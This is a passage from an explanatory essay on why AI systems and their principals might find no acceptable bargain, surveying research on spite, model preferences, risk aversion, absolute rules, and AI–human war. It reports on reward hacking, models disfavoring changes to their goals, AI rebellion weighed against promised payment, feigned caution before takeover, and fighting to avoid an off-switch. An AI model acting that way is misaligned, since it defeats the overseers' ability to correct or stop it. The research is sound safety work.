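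Human behavior suggests that conditional spite is more likely than a wish to harm everyone. Macé and colleagues think people rarely want to impose large costs on others unconditionally, but a preference for punishing wrongdoers is ubiquitous. They cite a review suggesting that people may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A vengeful system could have an ordinary bargaining zone until it believed someone had wronged it, so tests in friendly conditions might not reveal its vengefulness.

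Researchers can study such pressures with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the experimenters trained a team of agents to cooperate by exchanging messages, then replaced one with an agent rewarded only for its own results. They expected this agent to learn to send false messages if all the agents drew their rewards from a finite pool. Such lies would be evidence of selfishness, not spite, because the liar benefits from them. A test for spite would have to let an agent give up some of its own score to harm a rival when the harm could no longer improve that score.

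Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a system whose other goals have gone wrong, and they would like to know how often developers use training of this kind. They identify conditions that would favor spite but do not estimate how strong the effect would be.

### Whether models have stable preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what 23 language models already prefer by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated the questions, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

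Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

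For quantities such as numbers of lives, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' answers very well. On such a curve, going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, so an even gamble between 1 and 10,000 is worth the same as 100 for certain. Such strongly diminishing returns tend to widen a bargaining zone, but further gains never become worthless. The curves describe how models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, not how much matter or energy a model would want for itself.

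The evidence on spite and power is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models were "anti-aligned with specific individuals", which suggests that these models preferred outcomes in which those people did worse. Models of all sizes moderately favored outcomes that gave an AI more power without coercion. More capable models generally disfavored power gained by force, although a few still favored it.

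Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that rational systems will usually resist changes to their goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that a low ranking for such futures does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

A more direct test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the ranking procedure with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each task came in a pair of prompts. In one, a sponsor promised to fund something the model had ranked high if its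 entry won, and in the other, something it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranked high | Winning funds an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
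| "You are a world-class" essayist or translator | "You are a skilled" essayist or translator | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result could easily be due to chance, even with 8,400 pairs, including ties. The models wrote better when told to, so they weren't already doing their best. They may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything, but the last row suggests that promises about funding could affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings.

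Stated preferences can still predict some behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that an earlier comparison of models' principles with their choices used hypothetical cases for both. It also cites research that examined choices directly and found only moderate coherence.

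For a preference to count as terminal, it should stay the same when the question is reworded, affect what the system does when nobody is asking about it, and not depend on some further aim. Current models' rankings are fairly coherent but poorly linked to what the models do. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes how a system can have a motivation without a coherent long-term goal. Its example is a motivation to put a closing bracket after an opening one when writing code. A model could have thousands of motivations like this without having a terminal value that could conflict with another party's.

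A negotiation in which no deal suits both sides would also test whether models act on preferences. Suppose one model sells a painting for a principal who values it at $60, and another buys for a principal who values it at $50. If the models act on those values, they'll end the talks. If training has made them too eager to agree, they may settle on $55, which leaves each principal $5 worse off than no deal. An observer who saw only the agreement would wrongly conclude that some price had suited both principals.

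### Appetite for risk and resources

Risk-seeking can leave no division of a stake that all sides would accept, but most current models lean slightly risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They varied the sure number to find the amount at which each model valued the two options equally. The tokens could go to the model itself, to a person or to another AI.

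| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

A figure of 9.5 means risk neutrality here, because the sure amounts rose in steps and these models switched somewhere between 9 and 10. Only Llama 4 Maverick, choosing for itself, valued the gamble at more than its average, and its preference for risk was mild. A party that valued each share at its square, like the risk-seeking communities on the island, would value an even chance of 20 tokens at about 14.

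Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. When the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5's discount for risk grew from about 5 percent to about 15 percent. Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that more tokens would mean more computing cores for an AI, stronger steering of its later responses toward helpfulness, or more money for a person. Of the 20 reliable changes that followed, 18 were toward the sure option.

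Over successive generations, however, OpenAI's full-size models moved toward risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average payout. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

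If a system really wanted resources for itself, risk neutrality would be worrying, because it would mean that the system valued the last galaxy as much as the first. Two such systems can gain from peace only what a war would destroy. But a model that calculates an average in a choice game may be solving an arithmetic problem without wanting tokens. The experiment can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional tokens. It also used only gambles with even odds, whereas a real decision to fight might involve a small chance of an enormous gain.

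A different method gives similar results, but the preferences it finds are less stable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, although the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold. They always preferred an investment with both a higher average return and lower risk. But changing an investment's place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two.

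*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that some models have stable attitudes to risk, which differ from model to model. Buchanan and Foster's results partly support this, since a model's ranking of the investments was more stable than the strength of its preferences. Strength also matters for bargaining, because a system that needs 0.50 of the island under one wording of an offer and 0.55 under another could miss a narrow zone of agreement.

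Competition could make future systems more willing to gamble. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* compares a program that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth with one that has a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores zero. The reliable program's average score is nine times as high, but if only the top three win prizes, only the riskier program can win one.

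Training doesn't necessarily produce AI systems that want unlimited resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems that mainly want whatever made them successful in training, such as a high score on each action or continued use by their developers. People could often satisfy these preferences with few resources. A system that wanted only a high score on its current task would have no use for vast resources unless they helped it protect that score.

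### Rules that a system may not break

Some developers deliberately give their systems priorities that look absolute. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone make a biological weapon, whatever the argument. OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that no user or business customer can switch off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) loosely describes what companies are aiming for as "constrained instruction-following".

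A rule of this kind limits the system's own actions and doesn't require control of any part of the world. Two communities that each give the island absolute priority are in conflict because they can't both have all of it. A system that must never help make a biological weapon can keep its rule by declining to help, whoever holds the island, and so can a second system with the same rule.

The rule can still block a particular deal. Suppose an AI system negotiates for the wild-land community, and the temple-builders will accept a 0.6 share for their opponents only if the system helps them make such a weapon. The system must refuse, even if its principal would rather agree. The rule eliminates the bargaining zone only if the temple-builders would accept no settlement without that help. The wild-land community might also find a person willing to help make the weapon.

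Other rules could make peace easier. If A's system refused to take part in an attack, A might have to fight without it, and A's cost of war might rise from 0.1 to 0.2. A would then accept as little as 0.4 of the island instead of 0.5, and the bargaining zone would widen from 0.2 to 0.3. But A would also expect worse terms from B, which gives A a reason to choose a system without the rule.

A more serious problem would arise if training turned a limit on a system's own actions into a goal. A system that learned never to help make biological weapons might conclude that it had to prevent everyone else from making them. It might then demand control of every laboratory on the island. If a rival system gave absolute priority to a different use for the laboratories, the two systems would be in the same position as the two communities that both put the island first.

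Written rules don't guarantee that a model treats anything as absolute. Mikaelson and colleagues tested realistic cases in which a bad result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording these cases changed the models' choices by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in cases with no stated consequence. They tentatively suggest that some models treat the threshold as absolute. But many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were surprisingly insensitive to legal and moral constraints and treated each case as a calculation.

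Models also make comparisons that people tend to find outrageous. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that, if asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. That denial resembles the human reluctance to put a price on life, but the model's choices imply a finite exchange rate rather than an absolute priority.

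This is weak evidence that a model would carry out a taboo trade-off, because the procedure required it to answer "A" or "B" and didn't let it refuse. When Zhou and Ackerman attached harmful causes to the writing competition, models sometimes refused. The researchers excluded those refusals, and the judges still rated the remaining work worse than work written for no cause. The models seem to have been reluctant to contribute to harm even when they didn't refuse.

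### Proposals to shape preferences

The simplest proposal is to stop rewarding systems for their rivals' failures. Macé and colleagues suggest that developers score each system on its absolute results, add some reward for helping others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. When systems learn from people, developers could remove examples of pointless retaliation. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalize it there.

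Developers may not be able to remove every contest. In a safety technique called debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Developers would also want their systems to punish real cheating, but they lack good tests for telling deterrence from spite. Companies would be reluctant to adopt changes that made their systems less capable.

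Another objection is that rivals might exploit a system that lacks spite, since spite can win better terms. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because a rival may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have settled on its demands before finding out. Macé and colleagues are less sure that early training shapes a system's final goals. Preventing spiteful habits early could help even when the rest of training goes wrong, provided early habits become lasting goals, but it may achieve nothing if later training overwrites them.

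Developers can already change some preferences quite precisely, at least in the choices they test. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model toward a risk-aversion level of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new questions. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data.

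Forethought proposes making AI systems risk-averse about their own resources, so that a system with unintended goals would rather accept a modest payment than rebel. In its main example, a system values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. At $394 the value is already about 0.98, so owning the whole universe would add only about 0.02.

Suppose this system thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe, and that people have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebellion is worth at most 0.50 to the system. It values receiving $394 at 0.98, so a promise of that amount is worth 0.51 × 0.98, or about 0.50, and any larger promise will persuade it to cooperate. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would demand 98 percent of the universe.

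No promised payment is large enough to prevent rebellion if the system is more confident of winning than of being paid. With a 60 percent chance of winning and the same trust in people, it values rebellion at 0.60 and even an unlimited payment at no more than 0.51. Under extreme risk aversion, a very small payment is therefore enough for a bargain in one case, while no payment is enough in the other. Forethought hopes that a long record of honored payments would make systems trust the offer, but acknowledges that this may fail with systems powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning.

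Developers could also make a system too risk-averse. It might then steal $10 with near certainty instead of cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394. But Forethought thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk would be suitable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the system would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which developers might still be able to afford for a very capable worker.

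Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make four models risk-averse. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, then trained each model to behave as if it had been given the description even when it hadn't. The target character would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. The training questions were open-ended, but in the main test models chose from a list of gambles.

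The researchers also changed the format of the test, for example by replacing percentages with words such as "likely", and the results varied by model. The best-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for those trained on the original format. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the target threshold.

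As a side effect, all four models came to favor immediate rewards more, which could help or hinder a bargain. An impatient system has less reason to fight a war that would end the cost of guarding a border, but more reason to prolong a war it expects to lose, as in Spaniel, Bils and Judd's model.

In the Gemma models, the new caution carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to saving lives or handling another person's money. The weaker effect may be an advantage, because Forethought wants systems to be cautious about their own resources, while a principal may want its negotiator to take more risks on its behalf.

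These tests ask a model to imagine that it has a bank account, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that it would act on its answers. Forethought recommends paying systems real money and letting them spend it, subject to safety checks. It proposes training them on gambles below $1,000 and testing them on gambles of up to $100,000. But nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over the world, and a system that already had large ambitions might pretend to be cautious until such a chance came.

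A risk-averse system might also reason its way out of preferring a chance at $394 to a nearly equal chance at the universe. Forethought replies that this attitude is consistent. Some risk-averse agents reject a single bet but accept a long series of similar ones, which gives them a reason to reconsider. An agent with the proposed attitude lacks that reason, because if it rejects each of several independent bets, it also rejects them all together.

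Combining risk aversion with the wrong terminal value could be disastrous. Forethought describes a system that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to terrible outcomes. It might refuse a policy that would almost certainly help people greatly, because the policy slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to give such systems the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

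An ambitious AI system that rebels early and fails might not give everyone else the warning that some people may see as an advantage. In *Risk-averse AIs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant says people would probably dismiss the event as one company's mistake or never hear about it. The system's actions might also look ambiguous afterwards.

Developers could instead satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when they take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests doing so as long as nobody has caught the system behaving dangerously, and satisfying the preferences would not make the system less useful or substantially increase the risk that it develops larger ambitions.

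Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests that, if flawed training is going to teach a system unintended motives, developers should steer it toward a harmless desire for reward, which people could satisfy, and away from a desire for long-term power. But a system that wanted its high scores to last might also want to control the computers that recorded them, so even a desire that people could satisfy might lead to a conflict over control.

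## How common such conflicts would be among AI systems and their principals

Human disputes rarely involve indivisible or sacred stakes, and today's models act on their stated preferences too unreliably to be a guide to later systems. Estimates of how often advanced AI would leave two parties with no mutually acceptable bargain therefore rest on judgment rather than observed frequencies.

Clifton calls conflict that leaves a party no worse off "prima facie quite unlikely", because it requires an extreme preference such as pure spite. Clifton gives no figure, and is more concerned with milder preferences of the same kind, which still allow a bargain but make other causes of conflict more dangerous.

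An invented example shows why the milder cases could matter more. Suppose that fighting would reduce each party's payoff by 0.1, and that the parties' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to between 1 and 1.25, with every value equally likely. Ordinary parties can settle if the sum is below 1.2, so 20 percent of pairs fail. If every party has a spite level of 0.5, the sum must be below 1.067, so 73 percent fail. Every pair would have had an acceptable bargain if the two parties had agreed on the odds.

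An online essay about how people might one day share out the universe proposes giving the Earth and nearby space to everyday values, such as raising children, and distant galaxies to more exotic ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. It estimates a 45 percent chance that human values will be resource-compatible in this way, which depends on whether everyday values stay focused on nearby resources. Multiplying by the chances of three other conditions gives about 5 percent for the whole arrangement, though the essay acknowledges that further thought could easily change these numbers.

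A reader objected that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others, and argued that someone who sees wild nature as a hell of suffering can't compromise with someone who sees a fully managed world as torture. That goes too far, since even two such communities sharing an island could agree to leave part of it as bare rock. The author replied that these pairs are rare, because people who condemn wild nature usually care more about the far larger resources elsewhere. The author considers contested holy places a more common problem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

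Even if the 45 percent is right, the remaining 55 percent is not the chance of a conflict without a bargain, because it includes cases where a bargain exists. For example, two linear parties that want the same matter for different purposes aren't resource-compatible, but they have a bargain whenever war would destroy something they value.

### Between AI systems

An AI system that wants only what its principal wants would accept the same bargains as its principal. If two principals could reach a bargain, their AI systems would therefore fail to find an acceptable one only if training had given at least one system some further preference. Scoring systems against a single rival during training could create such a preference.

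A more likely case is a fight that harms people far more than it harms the systems. Clifton distinguishes conflict that is destructive by human standards from conflict that is destructive by the systems' own. Suppose two systems fight over data centers and black out a city, while each loses only 0.0005 of what it values. The range of bargains both would accept is then only 0.001 wide, and a slight disagreement about the odds of winning can eliminate it. People could widen the range to 0.101 by making each system forfeit something worth 0.05 on the same scale whenever it fought.

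The systems might also commit to incompatible demands before either knew what the other had done. Clifton suggests limiting the damage with layers of conditional commitments. Each system would commit to trying a second bargaining procedure if their first demands clash, and a third if the second fails. The second procedure could be a random draw between the two demands.

Rare hostile agents could in theory also prevent bargains between ordinary ones. Clifton considers programs that can read each other's code. Such a program might refuse to cooperate with anyone because of a "perceived risk of cooperation-punishers", which are programs that punish cooperators and spare those who never cooperate. Clifton thinks this implausible, and simple arithmetic supports that view. If a program gains 2 points from cooperating with an ordinary partner, and 5 percent of partners are punishers, it should still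 offer to cooperate unless it would lose more than 38 points to a punisher.

### Between AI systems and people

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war, mainly because the two sides might disagree about the odds of winning or be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, rather than because no deal would be acceptable to both.

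There are good reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Nobody can convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there would be no earlier war to learn from. AI systems might also analyze the same evidence quite differently from people. Goldstein adds that many people may assume AI systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 1. If an AI system put its chance at only 0.3, the estimates would total 1.3, and the sides could settle only if their combined costs of war exceeded 0.3.

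Goldstein doesn't discuss indivisible stakes by name, but comes closest with a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, writing that "No obvious compromise is possible". Even limited permission to improve would shift some power to the AI systems.

A small shift in power is still easier to bargain over than a large one. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually. Under Powell's rule, bargaining is sure to fail only if the power gained from one round to the next exceeds the surplus from peace. If that surplus is 0.2 in each round, a sudden rise in the AI system's chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.8 is too large, but ten rises of 0.04 are not. People might reasonably reject the slower path too, since the AI system would end up just as strong.

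Goldstein's other example is an off-switch. Suppose people would win a war with a probability of 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI system's expected payoff from war is then 0.3 (0.4 minus 0.1), so it would do better to accept 0.4 of the resources along with a switch that lets people turn it off. But once the switch works, the system can no longer fight and people could take back the 0.4, so a system that expects this fights at once.

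Both sides would have preferred the deal to the war, so the conflict comes from a commitment problem rather than an indivisible stake. An independent body that held the switch might solve this problem, provided both sides trusted it more than they trusted each other.

Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians or stop at a river, because each side has its own civilians and territory to protect. AI systems might have no civilians, and their data centers might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1.

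By the same figures, an unlimited war would be worse for everyone but would leave more room for a settlement beforehand. If the whole stake is worth 1, sides that expect a limited war will accept shares between 0.4 and 0.6, while sides that expect an unlimited war will accept shares between 0.1 and 0.9.

Human attitudes could narrow the range of acceptable bargains. Goldstein mentions research suggesting that people sometimes want members of an out-group to suffer, and thinks leaders might blame AI systems for lost jobs. Spite on the human side alone would rarely rule out a settlement, but one could become impossible if people believed that bargaining with machines over the control of society was a betrayal.

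However, Goldstein suggests that AI systems may not care much about land and might trade it for computing power, so that each side gets more of what it values. Other proposals include giving AI systems property rights so that trade raises the benefits of peace, letting them take part in democratic government, and setting aside a territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica.

People can learn little about their safety from the bargaining model if AI systems are far stronger than they are. Suppose an AI system has a 99.9 percent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.001 of the stake by fighting. It will accept any share of at least 0.998. People who expected to die in the war would agree, so a mutually acceptable bargain exists, but it leaves them with at most 0.002 of the stake. Goldstein sets such cases aside because models of strategic conflict don't apply to a person stepping on an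 anthill.

### Superiority through AI as a prize

Principals may be the most likely to think they are fighting over something they can't share. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the race for AGI between the United States and China as a winner-takes-all game whose prize is, in theory, the world. According to the article, both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

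Strategists call this prize a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It is indivisible in the narrow sense that two rivals can't both have it and half of it would not be decisive.

Unlike a holy site, superiority doesn't yet exist, and the rivals could agree that neither will have it. Suppose each values its own superiority at 1, a world where neither is superior at 0, and its rival's superiority at −3. If each has an even chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.5 − 1.5, or −1, to each, so both would rather stop.

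A clear favorite might prefer to race. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning, racing is worth 0.2 to A and −2.2 to B. A will give up the race only for something worth at least 0.2, but B would concede up to 2.2 to avoid it, so many deals would be acceptable to both.

The danger of the technology makes an agreement more attractive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, suppose the race might also end in a disaster that each side considers as bad as its rival's victory. If the chance of disaster is above 6.25 percent, even the favorite would prefer no race and would need no payment to agree.

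The Lowy Institute article describes a situation much like this. If both governments fear the technology but race because they fear each other, both may prefer an agreement that neither will build it. The obstacle is that neither can be sure the other has stopped.

How common these conflicts would be depends on motives as well as payoffs. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to rivals. A state that only wants to deny its rivals these advantages can be satisfied if nobody has them. But if two states each wanted to be ahead for its own sake, and cared about nothing else, their preferences would be exactly opposed, as with two parties that each have a spite level of 1. Most of the strategic writing is about fear. For example, Mazarr's *Promoting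 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that a great power might fear subjugation if its rival came close to superintelligence, and that powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### Whether anyone could win it

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop an enemy from smuggling a bomb into a port. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure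 against invasion.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney put the chance that the only country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50 percent. A note below the essay puts it under 10 percent, on the grounds that almost none of the proposed military uses would reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. With estimates this far apart, states could easily disagree about the odds.

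Nuclear weapons also make the strength of each side's values more important. Fearon compares war between great powers before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and an intense nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. A weaker side that cares more may therefore prevail in a nuclear crisis. Because nuclear war would be so destructive, ordinary parties would both prefer a wide range of bargains to fighting, but a leader who gave the stake absolute priority would accept any risk of escalation to secure it.

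If Fearon is right, states would be fighting over a prize that neither could win. They might still fight, because stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. A country could attack first if it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it.

Patell and Guest try to work out how the United States could reassure such a country. The country fears "trampling", their term for the United States using its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A promise not to trample faces Powell's problem of shifting power. If an aggressive government would gain 0.5 from trampling a rival and lose only 0.1 by breaking its word, its promise is worthless. A financial penalty that seems enormous today might also seem trivial after AI had made the United States much richer. Governments can change too, and adversaries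 may expect American leaders to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because the rival is probably unsure of several things. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to trample others. Together these give the rival a 15 percent chance of being trampled. If it considers a preventive war as bad as a 12 percent chance of being trampled, it attacks. Persuading it to lower the last estimate from 60 to 40 percent would reduce the total to 10 percent, and it would hold back. The numbers are invented, but the argument is Patell and Guest's, and it would make no sense if neither side could accept leaving superiority unclaimed.

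### Principals who forbid compromise

Some rebel groups already refuse to negotiate with the states they fight, and a principal like this could tell its AI system to do the same. The system would not need fanatical values of its own, because it would only have to follow instructions.

Delegating to AI could make such a principal more dangerous. Human movements depend on followers who may tire of the war or decide that the cause isn't worth dying for. Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a leader might build an AI workforce loyal only to that leader, perhaps one that controls robot and drone armies. Such a leader would have fewer people to persuade and be less likely to face the pressures that have led others to compromise.

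An AI system might also take its principal's words too literally. Suppose the leaders of the wild-land community say they will never sign away any of the forest, but would do so if the war became terrible enough. A system that treated "never" as an absolute rule would keep fighting even then, and the leaders couldn't call it off if they had lost contact with it or locked its instructions.

Systems that learn what people want by watching them could make a similar mistake. If they watched people during a quarrel, they might take anger for a lasting value.

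Developers could build in limits that fanatical principals can't remove. Patell and Guest's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Delaney thinks an AI that refused to help its own country disempower others would be a strong safeguard. But a state that wanted to dominate others would have a strong reason to build or steal a model without such a rule.

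The number of principals matters as much as the share who are fanatical. Fearon warns that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Even one in a million would be 8,000 people. Today, most such people have no chance of getting their way by force, so states rarely need to bargain with them.

### When one such party is enough

How common these conflicts are also depends on whether one party's preferences can prevent a bargain or both parties must have such preferences. One party that refuses to compromise or is purely spiteful can be enough, whereas ordinary spite and unforgivingness usually have to be present on both sides.

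Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of agents hold such a preference, independently of one another. Nobody knows the real share. A random pair would then have a 9.75 percent chance (1 − 0.95²) of including at least one of these agents and a 0.25 percent chance (0.05²) of including two. Conflicts without a bargain would therefore be 39 times as common if one party's refusal to compromise is enough to rule out a bargain as they would be if it takes two equally spiteful parties.

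The chances rise quickly in larger groups. Among 20 agents, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one holds the preference and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. If the share were 1 percent instead of 5, these figures would fall to 18 percent and about 2 percent.

One agent that refuses every compromise doesn't stop the rest from settling with each other. In a group of twenty agents, it belongs to only 19 of the 190 pairs. The other agents could also combine against it, which would lower its chance of winning a war. Some pairs without a bargain would leave each other alone, so fewer than 9.75 percent of pairs would fight for lack of one.

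The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI systems because many may be copies of one model, and different developers may use similar data and methods. The table compares independent agents with 20 identical copies, and with an intermediate case that has an even chance of all the agents sharing the same training result. Each agent has a 5 percent chance of holding the preference in every row.

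| How the agents acquired their values | At least one in a pair | Both in a pair | At least one of 20 | At least two of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.75% | 0.25% | 64% | 26% |
| Even chance of a shared result | 7.4% | 2.6% | 35% | 16% |
| All are copies | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared training makes it less likely that a group contains any such agent, but much more likely that both members of a pair hold the preference. Two identical copies are 20 times as likely to both hold it as two independent agents. Shared training would therefore mainly increase conflicts that require two spiteful parties, and would somewhat reduce those that require only one uncompromising party.

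Copies that want the same state of the world would have little to fight about, whatever their other preferences. The last row is more worrying if rival governments or companies each use copies of one model, and each copy is spiteful toward whoever opposes it. The developer would at least have only one model to test, and fixing the flaw before release would remove it from every copy.
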